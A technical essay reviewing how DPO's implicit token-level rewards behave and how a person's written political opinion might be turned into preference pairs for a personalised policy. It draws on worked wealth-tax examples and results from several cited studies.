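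| Token | Reference probability | Best policy's probability | Token's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| "no" | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| "moderate", after "a" | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| "heavy", after "a" | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.52 |

Apart from rounding, the terms add up to the implicit rewards of the whole statements (0.97, −0.03 and −1.03). The individual scores look odd, though, because "A" has a positive score although it expresses no opinion, and "heavy" has a negative one although this writer prefers a heavy tax to none.

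### Writing as a series of decisions

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as a single choice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO again with each token as a separate choice, which explains the odd scores. It uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Choosing a token adds it to the text, and a special end token finishes the text. Any step can have a reward, and the sum of these rewards is the person's reward for the text.

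How good a token is depends on what can still follow it. The function $Q^*(s,a)$ gives the total future reward from choosing token $a$ and then continuing with the best policy, and $V^*(s)$ gives the value of the state before the choice. Both take account of the penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta\big)$$

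A finished text has no future, so its $V^*$ is zero. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \exp\big( (Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t))/\beta \big)$$

A language model's last layer produces a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The model converts logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. If a policy is optimal for some reward, its logits multiplied by β equal the $Q^*$ values, up to a constant shared by all tokens at that point in the text. The scaled logits therefore act as estimates of total future reward, even though nobody explicitly trained the model to predict it.

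Combining the equations gives the meaning of a single token's score:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

A word's score is any immediate reward plus the change in the value of what could still follow. In the example, this value starts at 1.03 and rises to 1.52 after "a", because the moderate tax is still possible, so "a" scores 0.50. "Heavy" then brings a reward of 1, but the value falls from 1.52 to 0, so its score is −0.52.

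Blair and Larson build on this result. The usual way to judge a partial statement is to train a separate model to predict how it will turn out. Such models are hard to train, and a group would need one for every member. If a policy's token probabilities already contain the prediction, the group does not need these separate models.

### Likelihood mixes agreement with fluency

Adding up the token scores over a whole text makes the intermediate values cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the starting value remains. Writing $R(x,y)$ for the person's total reward and moving the reference policy to the other side gives

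$$\beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x) = R(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - V^*(s_0)$$

The last term equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, the normaliser from the derivation of DPO, and is constant for a given person and prompt. The middle term measures how probable the text was before training on that person's preferences. Raw likelihood therefore reflects both the person's agreement with the text and the text's fluency.

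Suppose β is 1 and a policy has to score two texts. The person opposes one of them, but it is fluent. They support the other, but it is awkward. Leaving out the constant, the scores are:

| Text | Reference log-probability | Person's reward | Raw log-likelihood | Ratio to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed, fluent | −20 | −3 | −23 | −3 |
| Supported, awkward | −40 | 3 | −37 | 3 |

The raw log-likelihood is 14 higher for the opposed text, so the policy is about 1.2 million times as likely to write it as the supported text. But the log ratio is 6 higher for the supported text, so under the Bradley-Terry model the person would choose that text 99.8% of the time.

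The size of this problem depends on β. With β at 0.1, the same rewards would move the log-probabilities ten times as far, to −50 for the opposed text and −10 for the supported one, and ranking by raw likelihood would put the two texts in the right order. A prompted policy has no β, so the effect of a pasted opinion on its probabilities has to be measured.

Besides fluency, the middle term includes anything else that made a text probable beforehand, such as brevity or stock phrases. If the reference policy is more likely to write arguments against wealth taxes than arguments for them, that leaning affects everyone's raw score.

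In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show that a model can rank texts accurately without being able to write a correct one. They described networks of points to a model with 1 billion parameters and trained it to prefer routes that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never wrote a correct route itself. They also prove that a policy can rank correct texts above all others by a fixed margin while the total probability of the correct texts rises by no more than a constant factor, so a text that was extremely improbable before training can remain so and still get the best score.

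In Blair and Larson's method, a member's reward for a token is $\beta \log \pi_i$, the raw log-likelihood under that member's policy. This is defensible for choosing what to write. Rafailov and colleagues show that searching for the text with the highest reward, after the penalty for departing from the reference policy, is the same as searching for the most likely text under the best policy. A group wants its statement to be readable as well as agreeable, and the reference term helps with that. But the score is a poor measure of how much someone agrees with an existing statement. Comparing scores between people is even harder, because each person has a different constant.

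Even for writing, more search isn't always better. Rafailov and colleagues summarised 256 Reddit posts using beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step and extends all of them. Keeping five raised the DPO model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. They interpret this as the search exploiting errors in the learned reward.

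### Correcting for length

A common remedy for raw likelihood's bias towards short texts is to divide by the number of tokens. Blair and Larson do this when they test whether a prompted policy's score for a statement matches the person's own rating:

$$s = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \log \pi(a_k \mid \text{prompt}, a_{<k})$$

where $M$ is the number of tokens in the statement. They evaluate group statements by perplexity, which is the exponential of minus this average. A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens had a typical probability of one in four. Neither measure subtracts a reference.

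Averaging corrects for length, but fluency still affects the score. If both texts in the table have 20 tokens, their averages are −1.15 and −1.85, and the opposed text still scores higher. If the awkward text has 40 tokens, its average becomes −0.93 and it scores higher instead, for a reason unrelated to the person's views.

Averaging the ratio causes a different problem. The starting value cancels in DPO because each text's total contains it exactly once. After division by two different lengths, it no longer cancels. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, work out what is left over when a text's reward is the average of its token rewards. For texts of $N$ and $M$ tokens it is

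$$\delta = \frac{N-M}{MN}\, V^*(s_0)$$

If the starting value is 10 and two texts of 10 and 20 tokens both have an average reward of 0.5 per token, their averaged ratios are −0.5 and 0. The longer text therefore looks better, although the average rewards are equal. Chen and colleagues replace the leftover with a fixed number during training and report that this works well enough.

The theory supports scoring a whole text by the plain sum of its log-ratios. This sum also needs less correction for length than the log-probability under a single policy, because a longer text usually has a lower probability under both policies and much of the effect cancels in the ratio.

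The training method SimPO nevertheless uses the averaged log-likelihood without a reference policy. In *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026), SimPO did worse than DPO on two chatbot benchmarks in all four combinations of model and training data. This is only indirect evidence about scoring, since the benchmarks measure the quality of the answers a model writes.

### Whether the right words get the credit

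A method that builds a statement token by token needs the scores to change at the words that matter. Researchers call this credit assignment. DPO could easily fail at it, because a preference pair shows which text a person preferred but not which words made them prefer it.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts could assign credit to individual tokens. In one post, someone had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed the offer in a correct summary to "250k" and the job to a "management position". The token scores changed at both errors and stayed much the same elsewhere. The scores also flagged "busted knee" in a summary of a post about shin splints, and "iPhone" in a summary of a post about choosing a video camera.

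The researchers describe these examples as qualitative and ask for a larger study. All four errors also contradict the posts, so they would be wrong for any reader. Recognising such errors is a different task from recognising words that one person would object to and another would welcome.

DPO's token scores were less precise in other examples. In two answers to a school mathematics problem, Chen and colleagues found that the scores were high for line breaks but not for most of the figures that mattered, such as "$133". *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) also found the scores imprecise in a pair of general chatbot answers.

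Chen and colleagues blame the use of the same probabilities for both writing and scoring, and they train a separate model to score tokens. Reinforcement learning produced better mathematical reasoning with this model's scores than with scores from a model that rated whole answers, even though the whole-answer model could be more accurate at ranking answers. Ranking finished statements well therefore doesn't show that a policy's token scores are useful for writing one.

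Zhao and colleagues argue that the bad examples reflect an early stage of training. They tracked token scores throughout DPO training and found that the tokens with the largest scores early on overlapped by only 56% with those at the end. When they used the changing scores to decide how far each token could move from the reference, an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on one chatbot benchmark rose from 40.8% under ordinary DPO to 50.6%. Freezing the weights early gave only 41.2%. The later scores evidently contain useful information, though the same model's rating on another benchmark fell from 8.2 to 6.9. The tracking shows that the scores stabilise, but not whether they end up identifying the right words.

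The same study found that token scores fluctuate most where the reference policy's prediction of the next token is most uncertain (a rank correlation of 0.86). This could be a problem for modelling opinions, because many words are plausible after "The country should have a", and the choice among them carries much of the political content. But the relationship was weaker for tokens with large scores, so a word the person feels strongly about may be less affected.

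A policy's scores for its own writing need particular caution. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model to turn questions into database queries. During DPO, its accuracy peaked and then fell, while the average implicit reward of its own queries kept rising. The share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. One of these queries contained a wrong token that had an exceptionally high score but never occurred in the training data. Adding written reasoning to the training data largely fixed this, and the model's scores then levelled off when its accuracy did.

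#### Word swaps in prompted policies

All of that evidence concerns models trained with DPO, but Blair and Larson tested prompted policies, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave a model a short user profile, such as "morning", and compared two versions of a text that differed in a word or two, such as "spaghetti" and "pancakes". For each token, they subtracted the log-probability with an empty profile from the log-probability with the user's profile. They then measured the absolute change in this difference between the two versions.

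The results are Z-scores, which count how many standard deviations a token's change lies above the average for the text.

| Profile | Words swapped | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | chicken / tofu | 2.69 | 3.69 |
| Lives in a cold climate | beach / mountains | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Lives in a cold climate | surf / ski | 3.31 | 2.86 |
| Morning | spaghetti / pancakes | 4.26 | 3.13 |
| Favours stricter gun control | less / more strict | 2.09 | 1.77 |

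Blair and Larson conclude that prompting is enough to produce localised credit assignment. The pattern is encouraging, but the test is rather easy to pass. Every token before the first swapped word has the same context in both versions, so its change is exactly zero, which makes the swapped word stand out. The measure also leaves out direction, so a profile that wrongly pushed the model towards "less strict" would score just as well as one that pushed it towards "more strict".

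Only the gun-control example resembles a stated opinion on policy, and its scores are among the lowest. The test subtracts a reference prompt, while the method for writing group statements does not. The test therefore supports the ratio more than the raw likelihood that Blair and Larson later use.

### Whose reward it is

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for a fixed reference policy and β, reward functions and $Q^*$ functions correspond one-to-one in the token-by-token setting. Since any model's logits can serve as a $Q^*$ function, every language model is optimal for some reward, including a model never trained on preferences and a model with the wrong person's opinion in its prompt. A personal policy therefore corresponds to some reward, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the reward is this person's.

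For a prompted policy, the ratio between a text's probabilities with and without the opinion in the prompt reflects everything the opinion changes, including topic and style. If the wealth-tax writer mentions the rich leaving, a statement that the rich do not leave may also become more probable, because it is on the same subject. DPO instead fits the ratio to choices between texts. How closely the resulting reward matches the person's depends on those choices, and many different rewards fit a handful of pairs.

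Even perfect data would leave some things open. For any function $\Phi$ of the text so far, replacing $r(s_t,a_t)$ with

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

gives the same best policy. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every text, all the additions cancel except for a constant that depends on the prompt, so the preferences between texts stay the same as well. In the wealth-tax example, one could pay the whole reward at the word that settles the statement, which would give "heavy" a score of 1. DPO's split gives it −0.52. Both describe the same person, so a negative score on a word doesn't show that the person dislikes it. Zhao and colleagues accept that the split is not unique and adopt DPO's version as a convention.

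Because of the constant, scores for whole texts are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. If a statement on wealth taxes scores 0.97 and one on railways scores 0.5, a reader cannot tell which the person agrees with more. A score of zero also has no special meaning, as with any Bradley-Terry reward. The implicit reward is always negative on average over the texts that the reference policy would write, once the trained policy differs from the reference policy, even if the person would be happy with every one of those texts.

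Another experiment by Razin and colleagues shows how a policy can fit its training pairs perfectly and still learn the wrong reward. They wrote four agreeing and four disagreeing answers to prompts asking whether a model agreed with a statement, then trained four small models to prefer the agreeing answers. On the original wording, the implicit reward ranked the agreeing answer higher every time. On paraphrases of the same answers, it did so only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. An ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs ranked all the paraphrases correctly.

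Words that could fill the same place in a text compete for probability, so training that raises the probability of "moderate" may lower that of "modest", though they mean nearly the same thing. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. This difference may partly explain why Swamy and colleagues found DPO's implicit reward worse than an ordinary reward model at predicting people's choices.

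That experiment was an extreme case because it used only eight fixed answers. Razin and colleagues also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a large set of chatbot comparisons, and the gap was smaller. The implicit reward ranked 64.6% of pairs correctly on new answers of the same kind, against 75.2% for an ordinary reward model, and 60.2% against 66.5% on paraphrased or translated answers. The implicit reward did better on mathematics and code, which neither had trained on, ranking 72.0% of pairs correctly against 62.1%. A personal policy's task would be closer to the paraphrase test, since members of a group often make the same point in different words.

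## Turning a written opinion into preference pairs

DPO trains on comparisons between texts, so someone has to turn a written opinion into comparisons. They choose a prompt, find pairs of answers to it, and decide which answer in each pair the writer would prefer. For example, the wealth-tax writer supports a wealth tax, but not one so heavy that the rich leave. The prompt could be "What should the country do about a wealth tax?", and the three statements from earlier give three pairs of answers.

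| Pair | Label | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| A (moderate tax) and B (heaviest tax) | A over B | The writer rejects a tax that drives out the rich |
| A (moderate tax) and C (no tax) | A over C | The writer supports a wealth tax |
| B (heaviest tax) and C (no tax) | Unknown | None, so any label is a guess |

Even the first two labels depend on assumptions. If the writer thinks a moderate tax would also drive out the rich, the preference for A over C no longer follows. But most readers would accept both labels.

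Paraphrasing makes the dataset bigger without adding anything about the writer. Ten wordings of each statement give 300 pairs of opposing statements, but these still contain only two facts about the writer, and 100 of the pairs depend on the guess. The extra wordings do add information about language, which may help the policy avoid the failure on paraphrases that Razin and colleagues found.

If the dataset leaves out pairs that compare B and C, the policy's ranking of the two depends on the reference policy and on what the network generalises from the other pairs, so it isn't necessarily neutral. Including these pairs, with B preferred in half and C in the other half, trains the policy to treat them as equally good, which is also a claim about the writer's opinion.

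Developers can get more pairs by pairing the person's own text with a model's output, having a model write or label pairs, asking the person to judge statements, or asking about the person's reasons in a dialogue.

### The person's text against a model's

The cheapest rule is that whatever the person wrote is better than whatever the model writes for the same prompt. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, built a method called DITTO on this rule. It needs fewer than ten texts from the person and works in rounds:

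1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the person's texts. The result is the reference policy.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each prompt.
3. Make pairs. In 70% of them the person's text beats an answer from the current model, in 20% it beats an answer from an earlier round, and in 10% a later round's answer beats an earlier one's.
4. Update the model with DPO and go back to step 2.

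This avoids the main obstacle to online training for one person, since the rule labels each new pair and nobody has to ask the person again. When Shaikh and colleagues generated all the answers at the start instead of generating fresh ones in each round, the win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 57.3%.

The DITTO researchers trained a separate 7-billion-parameter policy for each of 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles, using seven texts per writer. GPT-4 then judged which outputs were closer to unseen texts by the same writer. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts won 65% and GPT-4 with the texts in its prompt won 59%.

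In a second study, 16 people supplied four example emails each and compared the results without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons. GPT-4 won 51.6% when its prompt included the examples, and 46.9% when it included instructions that the participants had written and refined. The participants' own descriptions of what they wanted therefore worked no better than a few examples, which is a little worrying for the use of stated opinions because many of the participants were doctoral students used to prompting.

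Both studies measured style and fit to the task. Some of the 20 authors had written opinion pieces on controversial topics, but nobody checked whether a model trained on an author's texts would rank political statements as the author would.

DITTO looks like a good way to make a model write like someone, but I doubt that it also makes the model judge like them. Asked about wealth taxes, the model might write that the country should introduce a moderate one. The wealth-tax writer agrees with that, yet DITTO would mark the model's text as the worse of the pair. If six in ten of the model's answers already favoured a moderate tax, six in ten pairs would mark down a text that the writer agrees with. The two texts in such a pair differ in tone, length and vocabulary, so the policy learns those differences.

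A brief search found no studies that train a separate DPO policy on one person's free-text opinion and test it on that person's political judgements. DITTO has the closest training method. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) has a closer aim, since it trains one model for each person or party, but it uses survey answers instead of free text. It covers only a few people and parties because training a model for each takes so much computation, and many suitable surveys have too few questions per person.

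### Another person's text as the rejected one

Pairs differ more reliably in stance if the rejected text comes from a political opponent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024) takes such texts from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Smartvote asks candidates for the national parliament yes-or-no questions about policy and lets them explain their answers. The researchers collected about 100,000 of these comments, on some 200 questions, from three elections.

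Each prompt names a party, a language and a question. The preferred text is a comment on that question by a candidate from the party, and the rejected text is a comment on the same question, in the same language, by a candidate from another party. Because candidates wrote both texts, the model can't succeed by learning to tell human writing from machine writing.

The researchers trained Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, using ORPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. Its loss on a pair is

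$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred text. The second, weighted by λ, raises the odds of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, where a text with probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$. Stammbach and colleagues also tried DPO and RLHF, but stopped after the first outputs looked unsatisfactory. They did not tune any method's settings and expect that other algorithms could match ORPO, so their result is weak evidence against DPO.

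When asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities, ChatGPT answered yes in nearly the same words for all four major parties, including the right-wing SVP. The trained model gave four different answers, and the one for the SVP opposed the idea. Across all questions, the trained model's answers for different parties shared about half as many words as ChatGPT's. On MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones, the trained model scored 0.64, compared with 0.24 for ChatGPT, 0.49 for ChatGPT with examples in the prompt, and 0.38 for Llama 3 after ordinary fine-tuning.

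Human judges preferred the trained model's answers in about 60% of comparisons. The model won 60% of the comparisons decided on accuracy but only 44% of those decided on nuance. Losing nuance would be a problem for the wealth-tax writer, whose qualification about the rich leaving is half of the opinion.

This is a single pooled policy that takes the party as an input, and a party is a crude substitute for a person. Candidates from two parties may both support a wealth tax, in which case the candidate who wrote the preferred comment would also endorse the rejected one. A developer could prevent this by using Smartvote's yes-or-no answers to draw the rejected comment only from candidates who gave the opposite answer.

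More recent work also labels pairs by group. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) derives DPO pairs from the shares of Democrats and Republicans who chose each answer to 500 survey questions. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) marks each group's most common answer as preferred, so the same question can appear in two training sets with opposite labels. If 60% of a group gave the most common answer, the label is wrong for the other 40%.

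### Pairs made by a model

A language model that has read the opinion can write both texts in each pair, or label texts from elsewhere, so the person supplies only the opinion. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) does this with single sentences of feedback to a chatbot, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. GPT-4 invents prompts to which the feedback applies. The chatbot first answers each prompt without the feedback, then revises its answer to follow it. DPO trains on these pairs, with the revised answer as the preferred text and the original as the rejected one.

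Stephan and colleagues also work out what DPO learns from such pairs. Let $\pi^-$ be the model without the feedback and $\pi^+$ the model with it, and suppose each pair contains one text drawn independently from each. Given two texts in random order, the chance that $y_1$ is the one from $\pi^+$ is

$$\frac{\pi^+(y_1)\,\pi^-(y_2)}{\pi^+(y_1)\,\pi^-(y_2) + \pi^+(y_2)\,\pi^-(y_1)} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{\pi^+(y)}{\pi^-(y)}$$

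The pairs therefore fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with $r$ as the reward. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy, with $\pi^-$ as the reference policy, gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi^-(y) \left( \frac{\pi^+(y)}{\pi^-(y)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

When β is 1, this is $\pi^+$. If the feedback is a person's opinion, $\pi^+$ is the prompted policy, and a perfect run of DPO only reproduces it without the prompt. A smaller β exaggerates the difference the opinion made. Suppose a model that has read the wealth-tax writer's sentence gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

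| Statement | Without the opinion | Prompted policy, same as DPO with β = 1 | DPO with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: moderate tax | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| B: heaviest tax | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| C: no tax | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reward is −1.10 for B and −0.51 for C, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the writer would choose no tax over the heaviest tax 64% of the time, although the writer never stated this preference. The prompted policy makes C three times as likely as B. With β at 0.1, a common setting, DPO would make C about 600 times as likely as B, and a method that relied on the raw probabilities would treat the 64% prediction as nearly certain.

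The same limit applies however a model makes the pairs. The labelling model is given only the person's written opinion, so two people who wrote the same sentence would get the same pairs even if their other beliefs differed. By the data-processing inequality from information theory, the pairs cannot contain more information about the person than the opinion does, and everything else in them comes from the labelling model's assumptions.

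Those assumptions may usually be right. Perhaps most people who worry about the rich leaving would rather have no wealth tax than a ruinous one. But they would be wrong for anyone who prefers the ruinous tax, and training on more pairs from the same model would only make the policy more confident in the error. A policy made by prompting the labelling model would already contain the same assumptions, which weakens the case for replacing the prompted policies that Blair and Larson tested with ones trained on model-made pairs.

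Training can still help a model apply what it has read, because prompted models tend to use a preference where it is irrelevant. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a stored note that the user likes a lively home full of people made words such as "reunion" much more likely in an answer about a moody cat. To prevent this, Stephan and colleagues also train the model to imitate its original answers on prompts that look related to the feedback but fall outside it, and on prompts that are plainly unrelated. Their method followed feedback about as well as prompting did and reduced this misapplication by 30%. For an opinion on wealth taxes, though, someone must first decide whether it applies to a question about inheritance tax, and leaving that to the labelling model would add another guess.

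#### Filling in what the person left out

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had models generate more than a million preference pairs for invented users. The descriptions of these users often didn't show which of two answers they would prefer. One described a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals, and the two answers were about starting a career in digital marketing. One answer recommended practical work with small businesses and non-profits. The system added to her description that she prefers hands-on experience and connecting with local communities, then used the longer description to label further pairs.

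This is harmless for an invented user, because whatever the system adds about her becomes true. For the wealth-tax writer, it would mean inventing a view on B and C and training the model on it as fact.

Models also make mistakes when they judge on behalf of real people. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) found low and inconsistent agreement between models' judgements, based on descriptions of people, and those people's own preferences. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that a model agreed with human judges 90% of the time about which answer suited a user better, but those judges were graduate students who had read the same profile as the model. The result therefore shows that readers interpret a profile similarly, which is much easier than correctly judging what the person prefers.

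Dong and colleagues got better results by having the model rate its certainty. Its most certain judgements were better than those of human third parties. Ideally, a labelling model that could skip pairs would keep A over B and A over C and drop the pair of B and C.

### Similar wording, opposite views

Even when the opinion determines the label, the policy can learn the wrong thing from the pair, as work on text embeddings illustrates. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the usual measure of how similar two texts are, cosine similarity, compares the directions of their lists. A statement can be close to what a person wrote by this measure even if the person disagrees with it.

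Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested this assumption with "hard triplets". Each starts with a text by a real participant in an online debate. GPT-4o rewrites it once with the same stance in different words, and once with the opposite stance in nearly the same words. One participant wrote that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" gave a text with a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while a paraphrase that kept the participant's view scored 0.82.

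The researchers made 875 hard triplets and counted how often four embedding models put the agreeing text closer. They also used participants' real ratings and votes to test how often the models picked the statement that the participant had liked better. Guessing would score 50% on either test. They then used a Bradley-Terry loss to train the models on other hard triplets, made entirely from synthetic opinions.

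| Embedding model | Real preferences, before | Real preferences, after | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

The models had done better than chance on real preferences largely because people who share a view often use similar words. When wording and stance conflicted, three of the four models mostly followed the wording.

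The best model learned from just 750 triplets, and accuracy on real preferences depended on how the researchers built them. With an easy contrast, where the agreeing text reused the original wording and the opposing text did not, accuracy was 64.3%, slightly worse than with no training. It rose to 66.8% when only the opposing text was hard and to 68.5% when both texts were.

Razin and colleagues' paraphrase test suggests that a DPO policy has a similar weakness, although it is a different kind of model, so the same design seems worth copying. For the wealth-tax writer, a hard preferred text (A) would be "Large fortunes should bear a modest yearly levy, low enough that their owners stay." Two hard rejected texts would be "I support a wealth tax, even one so heavy that the rich leave" (B) and "I oppose a wealth tax, even one too light to make the rich leave" (C). These give two pairs, A over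 B and A over C. The method always pairs the opinion with a partial reversal of it, so it can't produce or label a pair of B and C.

The researchers also swapped the labels on some of the triplets to test how labelling errors affected training. With 10% of labels wrong, accuracy on real preferences hardly changed, and accuracy on hard triplets fell from 80.0% to 77.1%. With 30% wrong, accuracy on hard triplets fell to 64.1%, and with half wrong the training had no effect. These errors were random, but a labelling model's errors about one person would not be, because if it mislabels the pair B and C, every paraphrase of that pair repeats the error.

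### How much a written opinion settles

The same work tests fairly directly whether a written opinion determines how its author would rank other texts. Its real preferences come from 1,462 people in 11 datasets. Some answered surveys about abortion or chatbots, where they wrote free text and rated statements. The others used Polis or Remesh, online platforms where people write statements and vote on other people's.

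The best embedding model trained without any votes on the topic ordered 68.6% of pairs correctly. Results ranged from 61.9% in a Polis debate on universal basic income to 81.8% in one of the abortion surveys. Most participants had an advantage over the wealth-tax writer because they had written more than four texts each on average.

Embedding models capture meaning crudely, so part of the shortfall comes from the model and part from the texts. An earlier version of *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* used GPT-4o to sort 913 of the best model's mistakes by cause. GPT-4o attributed 61% to misleading similarity of wording, 17% to fine distinctions between values, and 20.5% to too little information in what the person had written. The share attributed to too little information was 73% in a Polis debate with short comments and 6% in the surveys, where people wrote more.

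By a rough estimate from these figures, the texts leave about 13% of comparisons open. The model got about 31% of pairs wrong, and about a fifth of those mistakes, or 6% of all pairs, involved texts that said too little. A guess on such a pair is right half the time, so the total share of open pairs would be about double that 6%. A better reader would fix the other mistakes, but the person would have to supply what the texts leave out. The estimate relies on GPT-4o's judgement and on a sample of mistakes that may not be representative, but it suggests that a few paragraphs settle most comparisons on a topic, while a sentence or two may leave a large share of them open.

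### Asking the person to judge statements

The wealth-tax writer's opinion is consistent with two rankings, A-B-C and A-C-B. Asking the writer to choose between B and C would settle which is right, but no number of model-made pairs could. Singh and colleagues describe the value of such answers in bits, since $N$ choices between two texts can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of person. They trained one shared model to read a user's past choices and adapt to them. In a study with real people, its answers beat those of a model without personalisation 70% of the time.

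Ratings produce pairs faster than one-by-one comparisons, because someone who gives five statements five different ratings has ordered all ten pairs. Those pairs are not independent, since five statements have only 120 possible orders, or just under seven bits of information. Ties also reduce the number of usable pairs. When 100 people rated the same five statements in one of the abortion surveys, about 15% of the pairs were tied.

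Turning ratings into pairs also discards how high or low each rating was. If the wealth-tax writer gave B a 2 out of 6 and C a 1, the training data would record that the writer preferred B to C, but not that the writer disliked both.

The number of answers a developer needs depends on whether people share a model. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe used votes on a topic to learn which features of a text's embedding mattered for that topic, which raised accuracy from 68.6% to 77.6%. About 50 comparisons per topic, pooled from all participants, were enough to beat the model trained without votes. A developer who trains a separate policy for each person can't pool votes in this way.

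One of DITTO's developers tested the harder case by labelling 500 pairs of emails written by the original model. DPO on those pairs never came close to matching DITTO with four example emails. Neither email in a typical pair was much like what the labeller wanted, so choosing between them revealed little. Asking the wealth-tax writer to choose between two bland summaries of the arguments for and against would also reveal little. A comparison is worth the person's time only if the two texts differ on something that the written opinion leaves open.

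### Drawing out reasons in a dialogue

Talking with the person can reveal those open points and the reasons behind the answers. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this for judgements about how an AI agent behaves. The person names a value, such as respect, and comments on a varied set of examples. A language model then suggests which features the person may be relying on and others they might consider. The person replies and can start again if their view has changed.

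Next the system looks for the example it is least sure about. If the model gives probabilities $p_1$ and $p_0$ to the labels "respectful" and "disrespectful", its uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

The system asks about the example with the highest uncertainty, $U$, and is designed to repeat this until $U$ is low for every example. Among the wealth-tax pairs, if the model gave A a 95% probability of being preferred to C, $U$ for that pair would be 0.1. If it gave B and C equal probabilities, $U$ would be 1, and the system would ask about that pair first.

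The researchers tested the system with 21 people who judged whether an agent picking apples in a small grid world was respectful, and with nine who judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. The conversations averaged 16 minutes for the first group and 18 for the second. The researchers then put each person's whole conversation into the prompt of GPT-3.5, which predicted that person's judgements of new cases. GPT-3.5 therefore served as a prompted reward model rather than a DPO policy.

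| Method | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Prompted model, with explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue improved the prompted model in both studies, although the second was very small. It outperformed plain labels only for respect, where participants disagreed more and only two relied on the same set of features. In the driving dilemmas, a small network trained on 30 labels did much better than the dialogue.

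For political opinions, a model could make DPO pairs from a transcript, treating it as a longer stated opinion. The reasons a person gives are useful because they can inform more than one comparison. If the person explains that a heavy tax would raise nothing once the rich had left, that supports C over B and also suggests how they would judge a tax on people who emigrate. The model's labels would still be guesses, but they would be based on more evidence.

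The conversation can also change the opinion it is meant to record. Several participants revised their idea of respect after the system suggested features they had not considered. Blair, Larson and Law regard this as a benefit, since people often form preferences by reflecting on them. But the model's suggestions can also influence the views it then represents, and a pair made from the first version of an opinion may have a label the participant no longer accepts.

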